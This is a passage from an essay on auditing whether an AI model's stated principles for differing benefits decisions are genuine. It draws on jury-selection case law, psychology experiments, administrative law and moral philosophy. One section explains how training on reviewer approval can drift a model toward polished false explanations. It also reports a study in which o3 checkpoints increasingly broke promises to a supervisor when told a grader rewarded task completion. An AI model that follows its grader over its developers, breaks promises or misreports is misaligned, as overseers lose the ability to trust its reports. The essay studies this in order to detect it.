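None of this helps if the procedure stops early. Terry Pitchford took part in a 2004 shop robbery in Mississippi in which the owner died. The prosecution struck four of the five black candidates for his jury. It said one had returned late to court, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The trial judge called each reason neutral and moved on, and the jury sentenced Pitchford to death.

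In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four, because the judge had never reached the third step. The majority said that comparing struck jurors with similar white jurors is "often the only way" to prove a violation. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the state court could reasonably find that the defence had never asked for such a comparison during jury selection. The ruling did not decide whether the reasons were pretexts. An office that asks a model for a principle and files the answer without testing it skips the third step, as the judge did.

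### Reasons that are true but make no difference

Comparing jurors fails to expose an invented reason when that reason is true of the person removed but not of the person kept. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, created this situation in an experiment with college students, advanced law students and practising attorneys. According to Morrison's *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, participants played a prosecutor with one strike left in a robbery and assault case that relied on DNA evidence. They had to strike either a prospective juror who was familiar with police misconduct or one who was sceptical about statistics. The first was black and the second white for some participants, and the races were reversed for others.

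| Candidate | Struck when black | Struck when white |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with police misconduct | 77% | 53% |
| Sceptical about statistics | 47% | 23% |

Changing a candidate's race from white to black raised his chance of removal by 24 percentage points. Yet 96% of participants gave one of the two neutral facts as their most important reason. Each fact was true of only one candidate, so a judge comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. Only reversing the races exposed the effect. Even then, nobody can tell which participants were influenced by race, because 53% removed the first candidate when he was white.

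The participants may well have believed their own explanations. Morrison points out that lawyers who don't notice the influence of race can't report it, while those who do notice have motives for hiding it, since admitting it would lose them the strike and make them look prejudiced. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reviews theories of moral judgment, some of which hold that people first judge somebody to be bad, and that this judgment then affects how they perceive the person's intentions and role in events. This would explain how people can invent reasons without lying.

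People can also change a general standard to suit the candidate they prefer. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants also rated how much each quality mattered for the job. They considered education more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but did not adjust the standard for the woman.

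Participants changed their view of what the job required rather than exaggerating the man's qualifications. In a second experiment, on a professorship in women's studies, the shift favoured women. In a third, participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

This is a closer parallel to the benefits model than the jury strikes are, because "a police chief needs a good education" is a general principle. It could have a scope, exceptions and a link to the purpose of the job, and still have been adopted only because the preferred candidate had a degree. The office can't detect this from the principle's content, so it has to check whether the model still applies the principle when doing so favours the other applicant.

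### Reasons presumed invalid

Washington State's highest court stopped requiring judges to find a lawyer's motive for striking a juror when it adopted General Rule 37 in 2018. A judge must now refuse the strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor, whether or not anybody intended to discriminate. The rule lists reasons that judges must presume invalid because of their past association with discrimination, including distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, being close to someone with a criminal conviction and having a child outside marriage. A lawyer who wants to rely on a juror's behaviour, such as falling asleep, must alert the court in time for somebody to verify it.

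California passed a similar statute in 2020. Courts there must presume a reason invalid if it is based on a juror's neighbourhood or personal appearance, so the Missouri prosecutor's complaint about hair would now be presumed invalid there. They must presume the same of a reason that applies equally to a juror from another group whom the same lawyer questioned and kept. The two jurors need not have anything else in common, so the statute doesn't require the full match that Thomas demanded. The lawyer can rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on the juror's ability to be fair.

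In Pitchford's case, the prosecution's reasons for striking three of the four candidates included something on Washington's list. But a list can exclude genuine reasons, since a man whose brother went to prison may really be biased against the prosecution. It also encourages lawyers to find a reason that isn't on it. Arizona avoided these problems by abolishing peremptory strikes. *Striking the Peremptory Strike*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that the Constitution allows states to do this.

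The office could write its own list of presumptively invalid reasons before it questions the model. The list would include principles such as "village applicants are more isolated" or "rural people have fewer sources of advice", because they describe the postcode in other words. The model could still rely on one of them, but only if the principle predicted verdicts on files where isolation and postcode don't go together. Presuming a reason invalid does less harm here than in a courtroom, because a model has no right to have its principle accepted. But the office risks throwing out a real consideration that resembles a stereotype.

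### A reason arranged in advance

Some decisions are the only ones of their kind, so there are no similar decisions to compare them with. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since his first days in office. His staff had looked for another agency that would request it, and Ross had then personally approached the Attorney General.

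Chief Justice Roberts found the evidence good enough to support asking the question. But he concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived", and the Court sent the decision back. He explained that the duty to give reasons is meant to produce genuine ones that courts and the public can examine. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before rejected an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Roberts also considered the case unusual, because officials often have unstated motives besides the reason they give, and such motives alone do not make the reason a pretext.

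The decisive evidence concerned how Ross had obtained the reason. In the benefits office, officials are the people most likely to arrange a reason to fit the result. They ask for the principle in 20 sessions, using several wordings, so they could report only the most respectable answer. An auditor learns much more from seeing that 17 of the 20 answers cite late notices than from seeing a single well-written answer. The office should therefore keep every session, including the wordings it abandoned and the answers it disliked.

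### Rewarding answers that reviewers accept

A prosecutor who gives a convincing reason keeps the strike. A model has no case to win, but training can produce a similar tendency. Suppose that a developer regularly asks a model to explain flagged pairs and that the model gives one of two kinds of answer. Reviewers accept 40% of its true but clumsy answers and 70% of its false but polished ones. The developer then retrains the model to imitate the accepted answers. Each round multiplies the odds of a polished false answer by

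0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75

If 10% of the answers are false and polished at the start, the odds are 1 to 9. After five rounds they are

(1/9) × 1.75⁵ ≈ 1.8

which means that about 65% of the answers are now false. No reviewer wanted this result, and the model needs no intention to deceive for it to happen. An office that never trains a model can cause the same drift on a smaller scale, by keeping whichever prompt or supplier produces the explanations its reviewers like best.

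In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that training can make a model more responsive to whatever scores it. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

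A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the two disagree. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is how often a copy shows behaviour f, the influence of the grader G relative to the developers D is

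R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f)

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The late version was also much more sensitive to what the documents said about the grader in a test that involved falsifying reports.

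The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, developers and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. The trend was weaker on some tests, and the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The training documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

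If a model breaks a promise because it believes the grader will reward it, its explanations may follow the grader's preferences too. Nobody in this study tested that by asking a model to explain a flagged pair, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The office can check whether a model's explanations follow preferences by telling it in some sessions that reviewers prefer practical explanations, such as slow post, and in others that they prefer explanations based on poverty. If the principle it states changes with the reviewers' supposed preference, the office should not trust it. An unchanged principle is less informative, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. They used training documents instead partly for this reason.

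### Safeguards and their limits

In court, the defence chooses which jurors to compare, because it wants to find comparisons that undermine the prosecution's explanation. The office should likewise let an outsider, such as a welfare rights adviser, choose the files that test the model's principle. The adviser needs access to the model and can only test the alternatives they think of. Because the model's verdicts vary at random, an adviser who keeps searching will always find some failures. The adviser should therefore report how many files they tried, and the office should rerun the files that failed.

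The office already records the principle's exact wording before testing. If neither the model nor its supplier has seen the tests by then, this prevents later adjustments like the prosecutor's switch from Fields's opinions to Fields's brother. But the model can still fit the principle to the flagged pair, since it has already seen both verdicts. Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment suggests also having the model rank the good excuses for lateness before it sees any file. The office has reason to be suspicious if the model leaves slow post out of that ranking but cites it as soon as a village applicant needs it. The ranking can still fail to expose an invented reason, since a model can list 20 excuses and later pick whichever fits.

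Developers should not train a model on whether reviewers accepted its explanations. They can instead reward it for stating principles that predict its verdicts on new files, which is harder to do with polished wording alone. The office usually has no control over this, because it buys a model that someone else trained, often partly on what users liked. Removing one reward may also not be enough. The o3 run did not train the model to justify flagged pairs, but the model still became more sensitive to its grader.

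Admitting an error should carry no penalty. A prosecutor who admits that race mattered loses the strike and may later lose the conviction, so lawyers have a strong reason never to admit it. Training can create the same incentive for a model. If reviewers accept "this was an error" less often than a polished principle, the odds calculation applies again and the admissions gradually disappear. But if admissions are always welcome, the model can use them to avoid explaining anything. The office can check for this using pairs whose explanation it already knows.

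The office's managers may have their own reason to prefer a doubtful principle to an honest admission of error, even if the model loses nothing by admitting one. An admission would require the office to reopen the refused applicant's file and perhaps thousands of others, whereas accepting a principle lets the refusals stand. Someone who is not accountable for the cost of reopening the files should therefore decide whether to accept the model's principle.

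## Judging the distinction and deciding what follows

Suppose larger tests confirm that the benefits model excuses lateness when the notice came late, and that it guesses from the postcode when the file has no delivery date. The office now has a faithful articulation, but someone still has to judge whether the principle deserves to be followed, because a model can accurately describe a bad principle. If the model had truthfully answered that it excuses people who write well because they complain more when refused, that principle could have predicted its verdicts just as well.

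### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can work through four questions in order:

1. Does the distinction serve the purpose of the decision?
2. Is the tested feature only a proxy, and could the office use the real feature instead?
3. Is the use of the feature forbidden, however accurate it is?
4. Would the reviewers accept the rule in cases where it goes against them?

Purpose comes first because it is the quickest to check, and a principle that fails this check needs no others. A late notice affects whether somebody had a fair chance to apply, but good writing does not.

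Judging a proxy requires counting the errors it would cause. Suppose 70% of notices to remote villages arrive late and 20% of notices to towns do, and the office receives 100 late applications from villages and 1,000 from towns. A model that went by postcode alone would excuse 30 villagers whose notices came on time and refuse 200 town applicants whose notices came late. It would be right about most people in both groups and still get 230 cases wrong. The office has no good reason to keep relying on postcodes if it can get the delivery date from the postal service or the applicant.

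Some features can't justify different treatment even when they predict accurately. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference. The reviewer should ask whether a feature is acceptable after asking about proxies, because any replacement feature has to be checked as well as the original. A delivery date seems harmless, but a postcode may be unacceptable if the villages and towns differ in ethnic make-up.

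The last question guards against reviewers who like a rule because of the person it helps. Reviewers should consider the villager the rule refuses because the notice came the next day, and the 400 town applicants it would excuse after a strike at the sorting office. A reviewer who objects to excusing the 400 probably wanted to help villagers and had no view about late notices. The office can also have reviewers commit to the rule before telling them which group it favours, a precaution that worked in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment.

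### Reflective equilibrium and consistency reasoning

Philosophers have described this kind of judging in two main ways. One is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman applied to logic in 1955 and John Rawls made famous in his 1971 book on justice. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. In the wide version, both must also fit the person's background beliefs, such as beliefs about what deadlines are for.

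A reviewer who accepts the principle about late notices might next meet an applicant whose notice came late but who had learned the deadline by phone on the first day. Excusing that applicant seems wrong, so the reviewer adds an exception to the principle. The reviewer then meets a town applicant whose notice took nine days. The reviewer would have refused this applicant out of habit, but the principle seems more reliable than the habit, so the reviewer excuses the applicant.

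Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, points out that the judgments a person starts from must not conflict, because otherwise nobody can tell what the principles have to fit. A flagged pair consists of two judgments that seem to conflict. In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described how people resolve such conflicts and called the process moral consistency reasoning.

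Campbell and Kumar's main example comes from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at a family's door. The mother thought they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would kill the whole family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if Marius were in Jan's place. She could find no relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decided to save Jan. Wanting to hand Jan over and wanting another family to save Marius was not a logical contradiction, since the two responses concerned different people. Campbell and Kumar call such responses practically inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case.

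Paulo sets out the steps using a comparison by Peter Singer. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes. Many also think they may buy luxuries with money that could have fed a starving child abroad.

1. Each case produces a quick, intuitive response.
2. Slower reasoning notices that the cases are alike and the responses differ, and suggests a difference that might matter, such as distance.
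3. If distance does not seem to matter on reflection, the person feels the inconsistency and wants to resolve it.
4. The person either revises the less tenable response or proposes another difference.
5. The person tests the new difference on new cases, and the process starts again.

Someone might propose, for example, that only one person can save the drowning child, while millions could feed the starving one. Singer answered by imagining other people at the pond who do nothing. The duty to help seems unchanged, so the number of possible helpers does not explain the difference between the two cases. The benefits office uses the same technique when it writes a file for a villager whose notice came the next day.

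Consistency does not determine which response should change. Marius's mother could have replied that a family in Oslo should surrender him too, and the office could make its two responses consistent by refusing the villager. Paulo also argues that Campbell and Kumar's account covers too little, because it stops once the conflict between the cases is resolved. He thinks the reasons for being consistent are also reasons to formulate general norms. An office with thousands of files needs such a norm, so its reviewers have to resolve the conflict between the two cases and then test the resulting principle against their other judgments.

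The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that the order in which people read hypothetical cases affects how they judge them, even among professional philosophers. Two reviewers should therefore work through the same cases in opposite orders.

### The possible outcomes

| What the reviewers find | What the office does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature itself matters | Accepts the principle and amends the list of irrelevant features | Applicants must hand in documents in person, and villagers live hours away |
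| The principle is sound, but the feature is a proxy | Accepts the principle and replaces the proxy | Late notices |
| The principle is too vague or predicts badly | Asks again | "Exceptional circumstances" |
| The principle is bad or forbidden, or the model made a mistake | Treats the difference as an error | Excusing people who write well |

If the feature itself matters, the office should change the list as little as possible. Distance may matter for applicants who have to travel but not for those who apply online, so testers should keep changing the postcodes of online applicants.

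Under the benefits model's principle, the office should replace the proxy, postcode, with the date the notice arrived. Adding the date may not be enough, because the model still excused rural applicants more often in the 60 new files, all of which gave the date. Postcode therefore stays on the list of irrelevant features. Other details, such as a village name or a telephone code, can also reveal where somebody lives, so the office repeats the invariance test with those. If nobody knows when a notice arrived, the office can assume the same delivery time for everyone until the applicant shows otherwise.

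Asking again needs a limit, set in advance. If an invented principle has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck, five independent attempts give a chance of

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

that at least one will pass. Two attempts keep this to 19%.

When the office treats a difference as an error, it still has to work out which verdict was wrong. It should decide each file under the law on late applications and reopen the refusals that turn out to be mistaken. Reclaiming mistaken payments from villagers who did nothing wrong would be harsh, so the office may prefer to let those payments stand and decide only future cases differently.

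### How far to trust the model's sense of relevance

Reviewers will be more inclined to accept a distinction if they think the model is good at noticing what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with lay people: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each moral problem, the models and people listed the relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and named any further information they needed. Another 590 people judged the answers in pairs. On 12 problems from published research, no model did worse than the lay people on any of these tasks, and four did better at picking out relevant features.

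Published problems usually leave out irrelevant detail, which makes the relevant features easier for a model to find. For a second experiment, the team wrote 12 new stories that buried the relevant facts in irrelevant detail. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, although Claude and DeepSeek had done better than lay people in the first experiment. The other three models did about as well as lay people. The gaps were modest. The scores imply that a judge would prefer Claude's list to the lay one about 41% of the time, Gemini's 45% and DeepSeek's 47%.

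The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers used only the best of several lay answers to each story. The judges rated moral philosophers no higher than lay people. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or the judges, who were members of the public, may not have rewarded what philosophers do well.

A benefits file full of irrelevant detail resembles the second experiment more than the first, but all six models are now old. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the relevant features of 1,000 short cases with and without added noise, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Software then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models' average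 scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Noise often changed the number of features a model listed, but apparently not their substance.

This is good evidence that irrelevant detail no longer makes leading models do much worse, but it doesn't establish that their lists are right. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving the same generic answer to every case would score perfectly. They also relied on earlier studies in assuming that models do well on cases without noise, and did not compare the new models with lay people. An average over a whole list can stay high even when the list omits one feature, which in a late application could be the date of the notice.

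Models can also agree with people on ordinary cases but respond differently from them when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the hostages the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break the rule. The stated benefits had the largest effect on most models. Among 132 people who answered a smaller set of 20 dilemmas, the family version had the largest effect, at 12 points, and the stated benefits had the smallest, at 8.

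A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers would shift as people's did when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's for two of the three changes. Human judgment is not always the right standard, though. An official who made exceptions for relatives would be breaking the rules, so a benefits office should prefer a model that gives less weight to family ties than people do.

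Haas and colleagues warn in *Nature* of a "facsimile problem". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the problem as follows: a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. It also describes a method that judges a model's competence by whether its justification survives criticism. This method suits the office because its reviewers can assess a principle on its merits, whoever proposed it. Before examining a new distinction, reviewers can use the model's record to estimate the chance that it is sound. If they found nine of the model's last 30 faithful distinctions sound, a new faithful one has roughly a 30% chance.

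### What applies while the review is under way

A review may take weeks, so the office has to decide whether the model's distinction applies to applications that arrive in the meantime. American courts face a similar choice when they remand a decision, sending it back to the agency that made it. They ordinarily cancel the decision, but sometimes leave it in force while the agency tries again. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) reports that lower courts generally accept leaving a decision in force in limited circumstances, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice. The power to cancel is also in dispute. In October 2026, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel agency rules for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

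The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision. Congress had told the Commission to recover all its costs from the businesses and institutions it regulates, and to divide them "fairly and equitably". The Commission exempted non-profit colleges from annual fees because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal, a uranium processor, complained that it could not pass on the cost either. The court sent the fee rules back for a better explanation but left them in force.

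The court weighed how serious the flaws were, and so how doubtful it was that the agency had chosen correctly, against the disruption from "an interim change that may itself be changed". Cancelling the rules would have forced the Commission to refund fees it might later have been able to justify. Williams had used the same approach in a 1990 case in which the Labor Department had exempted a coal mine from a ventilation rule on condition that it installed carbon monoxide detectors. The court left the exemption in place and asked for better reasons.

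The NRC dropped the colleges' fee exemption in July 1993 because it could not find an adequate justification for it, which left colleges owing $62,100 a year for each research reactor licence. The colleges objected, and NRC staff visited several to see what they did with nuclear materials. The NRC restored the exemption in 1994, after the colleges argued that their reactors had public benefits that the fees would destroy (NRC, 1994). The court had suggested a reason of this kind. An office that overrides a distinction as soon as its first explanation fails may also have to restore it later.

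*Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* (2023) combines the two parts of the test in a formula adapted from the law on temporary injunctions. Let P be the chance that the agency will be unable to justify its decision. Let K be the harm from keeping a decision that it cannot justify, and C the harm from cancelling one that it can. The court should leave the decision in force if

P × K < (1 − P) × C

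For the benefits office, let s be the chance that the distinction is sound, so that P = 1 − s. Suppose overriding a sound distinction costs 5, because a villager with a good excuse goes without money, and following an unsound one costs 2, because the office pays somebody it should have refused. The office should follow the distinction if

2(1 − s) < 5s, so 2 < 7s, so s > 2/7 ≈ 29%

At the starting estimate of a 30% chance that the distinction is sound, following it has an expected loss of 1.4 and overriding it has an expected loss of 1.5. The office should therefore follow it for now, even though it is probably unsound.

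The answer depends on which harms the office counts. If it also counts the unfairness to town applicants whom the model refuses in the meantime, the harm from following an unsound distinction might rise from 2 to 6. The threshold would then be 6/11, or 55%, and the office should override. Judges also disagree about which harms to count. In one case about endangered species, a judge called the costs to transport and energy projects irrelevant, while another judge began with southern Alaska's need for natural gas. The office should choose which harms to count before it calculates, or it can pick whichever numbers give the answer it wants. Whatever the result, the office should not use a forbidden feature, even for a week.

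The formula also counts only harm that a later decision can't undo, so the office can reduce the stakes by making refusals provisional and paying arrears to anyone it later excuses. The office's third option is to excuse every town applicant whom the model would have excused with a village postcode. Some people would wrongly receive money, but nobody would lose money because of their address.

Leaving a doubtful decision in force can encourage delay and invented reasons. *Remand Without Reversal* (Wu and Williams, 2000) calls the practice an unfortunate habit because it lets officials explain afterwards what they could not justify at the time. Courts still use it. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left an offshore oil and gas lease sale in force after finding that the federal agency responsible had not looked hard enough at the environmental consequences. A deadline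 would reduce the problem, as *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* suggests. The benefits office could let the distinction lapse after 30 days unless reviewers have accepted it.

### Whether accepted distinctions should bind later decisions

People who give a reason commit themselves to it, so the office has grounds to treat a distinction as binding once it has accepted it. Applicants and their advisers could then rely on it, and somebody refused in April could point out that the office excused the same delay in March. Officials would also find it harder to choose a new principle whenever they disliked a result. Campbell and Kumar similarly argue that people who don't care about being consistent become unpredictable and lose others' trust.

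The objection is that reviewers accept a distinction after seeing a few dozen files, and a model may then apply it to thousands. A mistake that a human official would make a few times a month could spread through the whole caseload before anyone noticed. Court precedents usually come from disputes in which each side could argue its case, but the office may accept a model's principle without hearing from any applicant. Over time, many such principles could add up to a policy that no legislator or senior official chose.

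Accepted distinctions should bind by default. Officials would follow them unless they recorded a reason for departing, and applicants could always argue that their case was different. English law already has a similar rule for public bodies, which may adopt a policy but must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Each distinction should have an expiry date, and the office should review it sooner if the deadline, the postal service or the model changes.

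Rejected distinctions should bind later decisions in the same way. If reviewers decide in March that poor broadband does not excuse lateness, they should not accept it as an excuse in June from a more sympathetic applicant without explaining what has changed.

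## When the distinction cannot be put into words

Suppose the benefits office has used up its two attempts at getting a principle. Every answer was vague or predicted the model's decisions badly, but each time the office reruns the same pairs, the model still decides the two cases in each pair differently, too consistently for the difference to be noise. Reviewers have no stated principle to judge. The model may be following a bad pattern, or a sound one that it can't describe. People often judge cases by patterns they can't describe, and psychologists have measured how often with tests much like the office's.

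### What people can explain about their own judgments

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote 18 pairs of dilemmas in which the two cases differed in a single factor. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people further along the track. Three other dilemmas each change one thing:

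- **Action or omission.** Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't.
- **Contact or no contact.** Frank pushes the man off with his hands.
- **Intended or foreseen harm.** Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, and the same lever happens to drop a man in its path.

Visitors to a website rated how permissible each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers analysed ratings from 332 people and found that the average ratings of the two cases differed significantly in 17 of the 18 pairs. People judged harm more harshly if somebody caused it by acting, by touching the victim or as a means to an end. The researchers then showed people pairs they had personally rated differently in this way, reminded them of their ratings and asked them to justify the difference.

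A justification counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could explain the ratings, even if the researchers had a different one in mind. The table shows the percentage of the 526 justifications with each feature, and some had more than one.

| | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Intended or foreseen harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
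| Unsure how to justify the difference | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a slip or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Some of these people may have had nothing to explain, since most of the intended-or-foreseen pairs differed by half a point or less on average, and many individual differences were probably noise. But several of the contact pairs had equally small differences, and people explained those much better. The three principles also still differed in how well people explained them when Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of the differences.

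Many people blamed a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, and did so more often when the distinction was hard to state. If a model calls a difference an error but repeats it in all ten reruns, the difference was not a slip.

Putting a principle into words is useful because people can't reject it until they know what it is. Most people could identify physical contact as the difference, but some then rejected it as a reason. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, a view that was "hard to justify now".

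Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked similar questions of about 5,000 people from 120 countries. Of those who judged first, 89% would let a passenger turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but only 11% would let a bystander shove a heavy man in front of it. The researchers examined 597 explanations of this difference and set aside 267 that were blank or added facts to the story. Of the rest, 70% were insufficient. Only 41% of explanations from people who had read some moral philosophy were sufficient, compared with 27% from other people.

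The team also wrote a pair of cases that differed only in whether one man's death was a means of saving the five or a side effect. When different people judged each case, 56% permitted the death as a means and 72% as a side effect. When the same people saw both cases in one sitting, only 5.8% judged them differently. To find more such people, the team sent some earlier participants the other case an average of about 20 weeks later. This produced 23 clear explanations, three of which were sufficient.

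That sample is tiny, but the effect of judging cases in one sitting matters for the benefits office. A model given both files at once may recommend the same result for both just to avoid an obvious inconsistency. The office should rely on the separate runs to decide whether the difference remains.

### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy made the stronger claim that people keep some moral judgments even when they have no reason for them. They told about 30 American students a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once. The pair use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was acceptable. After an interviewer answered objections by pointing out that nobody had come to harm, the figure rose only to 32%. Many of the others eventually said they couldn't explain it but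 just knew it was wrong.

Critics think the students had reasons but believed the interviewer had ruled them out. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' act. Fifteen of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed the act would be free of bad consequences. When the researchers pointed this out, most said they had felt pressed to drop that reason or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

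In another study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who accepted that the act was harmless, believed that harmless acts can't be wrong, and still condemned it. They found one who would not resolve the contradiction. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) suggests that many people object to the risk. Most of us would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. When the researchers drew attention to harms that could have happened but didn't, people judged such acts more harshly.

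McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested people outside the West and counted them as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Across four stories, 50% of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants chose it at least once. In a third sample, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, between 9% and 19% chose it for any one story. Dumbfounding did not require a taboo, since 26% of the Indian participants chose this answer for pushing a man off a bridge to save five people, compared with 18% for the story about the siblings. McHugh and colleagues also argue that about half of the people excluded under Royzman's criteria should not have been.

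Their own measure has a weakness. Anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page, so some people may have chosen the other answer to save effort. Dumbfounding is most likely real but less common than the original interviews suggested.

The critics' point is more useful to the benefits office. If the request rules out postal delays as an excuse, a model that relies on them may reply that it has no principle. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when they had to justify their opinion of the person instead of the act. So before giving up, the office could also ask the model what it inferred about each applicant, such as whether they knew about the deadline in time.

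### The argument for judging without reasons

Lord Mansfield, the leading English judge of the eighteenth century, is said to have advised a new colonial governor who had good sense but no legal training and would have to act as the colony's judge. Mansfield told him to decide boldly, because his decisions would probably be right, but never to give reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. John Stuart Mill retold the story in *A System of Logic* (1843) and explained that such a judge relies on impressions from past experience without turning them into general principles, so any reason the judge gives is an afterthought.

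The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a more radical argument for the same conclusion. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on principles. Borrowing a book normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Such exceptions can have exceptions too, and Dancy doubts that anyone could list them all. In his view, a good judge sees how the considerations in a particular case affect one another. If he is right, even an excellent judge may have no general principle to state when asked for one.

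Giving reasons can also make a judgment worse. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't analyse their reasons. Wilson and Schooler thought the first group had focused on features that were easy to put into words but had little to do with quality.

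Those students gave reasons before they rated the jams, so the office avoids this danger if it asks for a principle only after the verdict. The danger arises if the office demands reasons before every decision, or if a developer trains the model to decide only on grounds it can state easily.

These arguments show that silence does not prove error, but it can still be evidence of error. Suppose half of the model's regular differences are sound and half are mistakes, and that it never finds a usable explanation for a mistake. If it fails to explain a sound difference as rarely as people failed with action and omission (19%), the chance that an unexplained difference is sound is

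0.19 / (0.19 + 1) ≈ 16%

If it fails as often as people did with intended and foreseen harm (68%), the chance is

0.68 / (0.68 + 1) ≈ 40%

If a model doesn't state a distinction, that is therefore strong evidence against one that would be easy to state, but weak evidence against one that would be hard to state. The figures come from people and may not apply to a model, although Sherburn and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could follow rules it couldn't state. To estimate how often its own model fails in this way, the office can train a copy to follow a known rule and ask the copy to state it.

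### Replies to the argument

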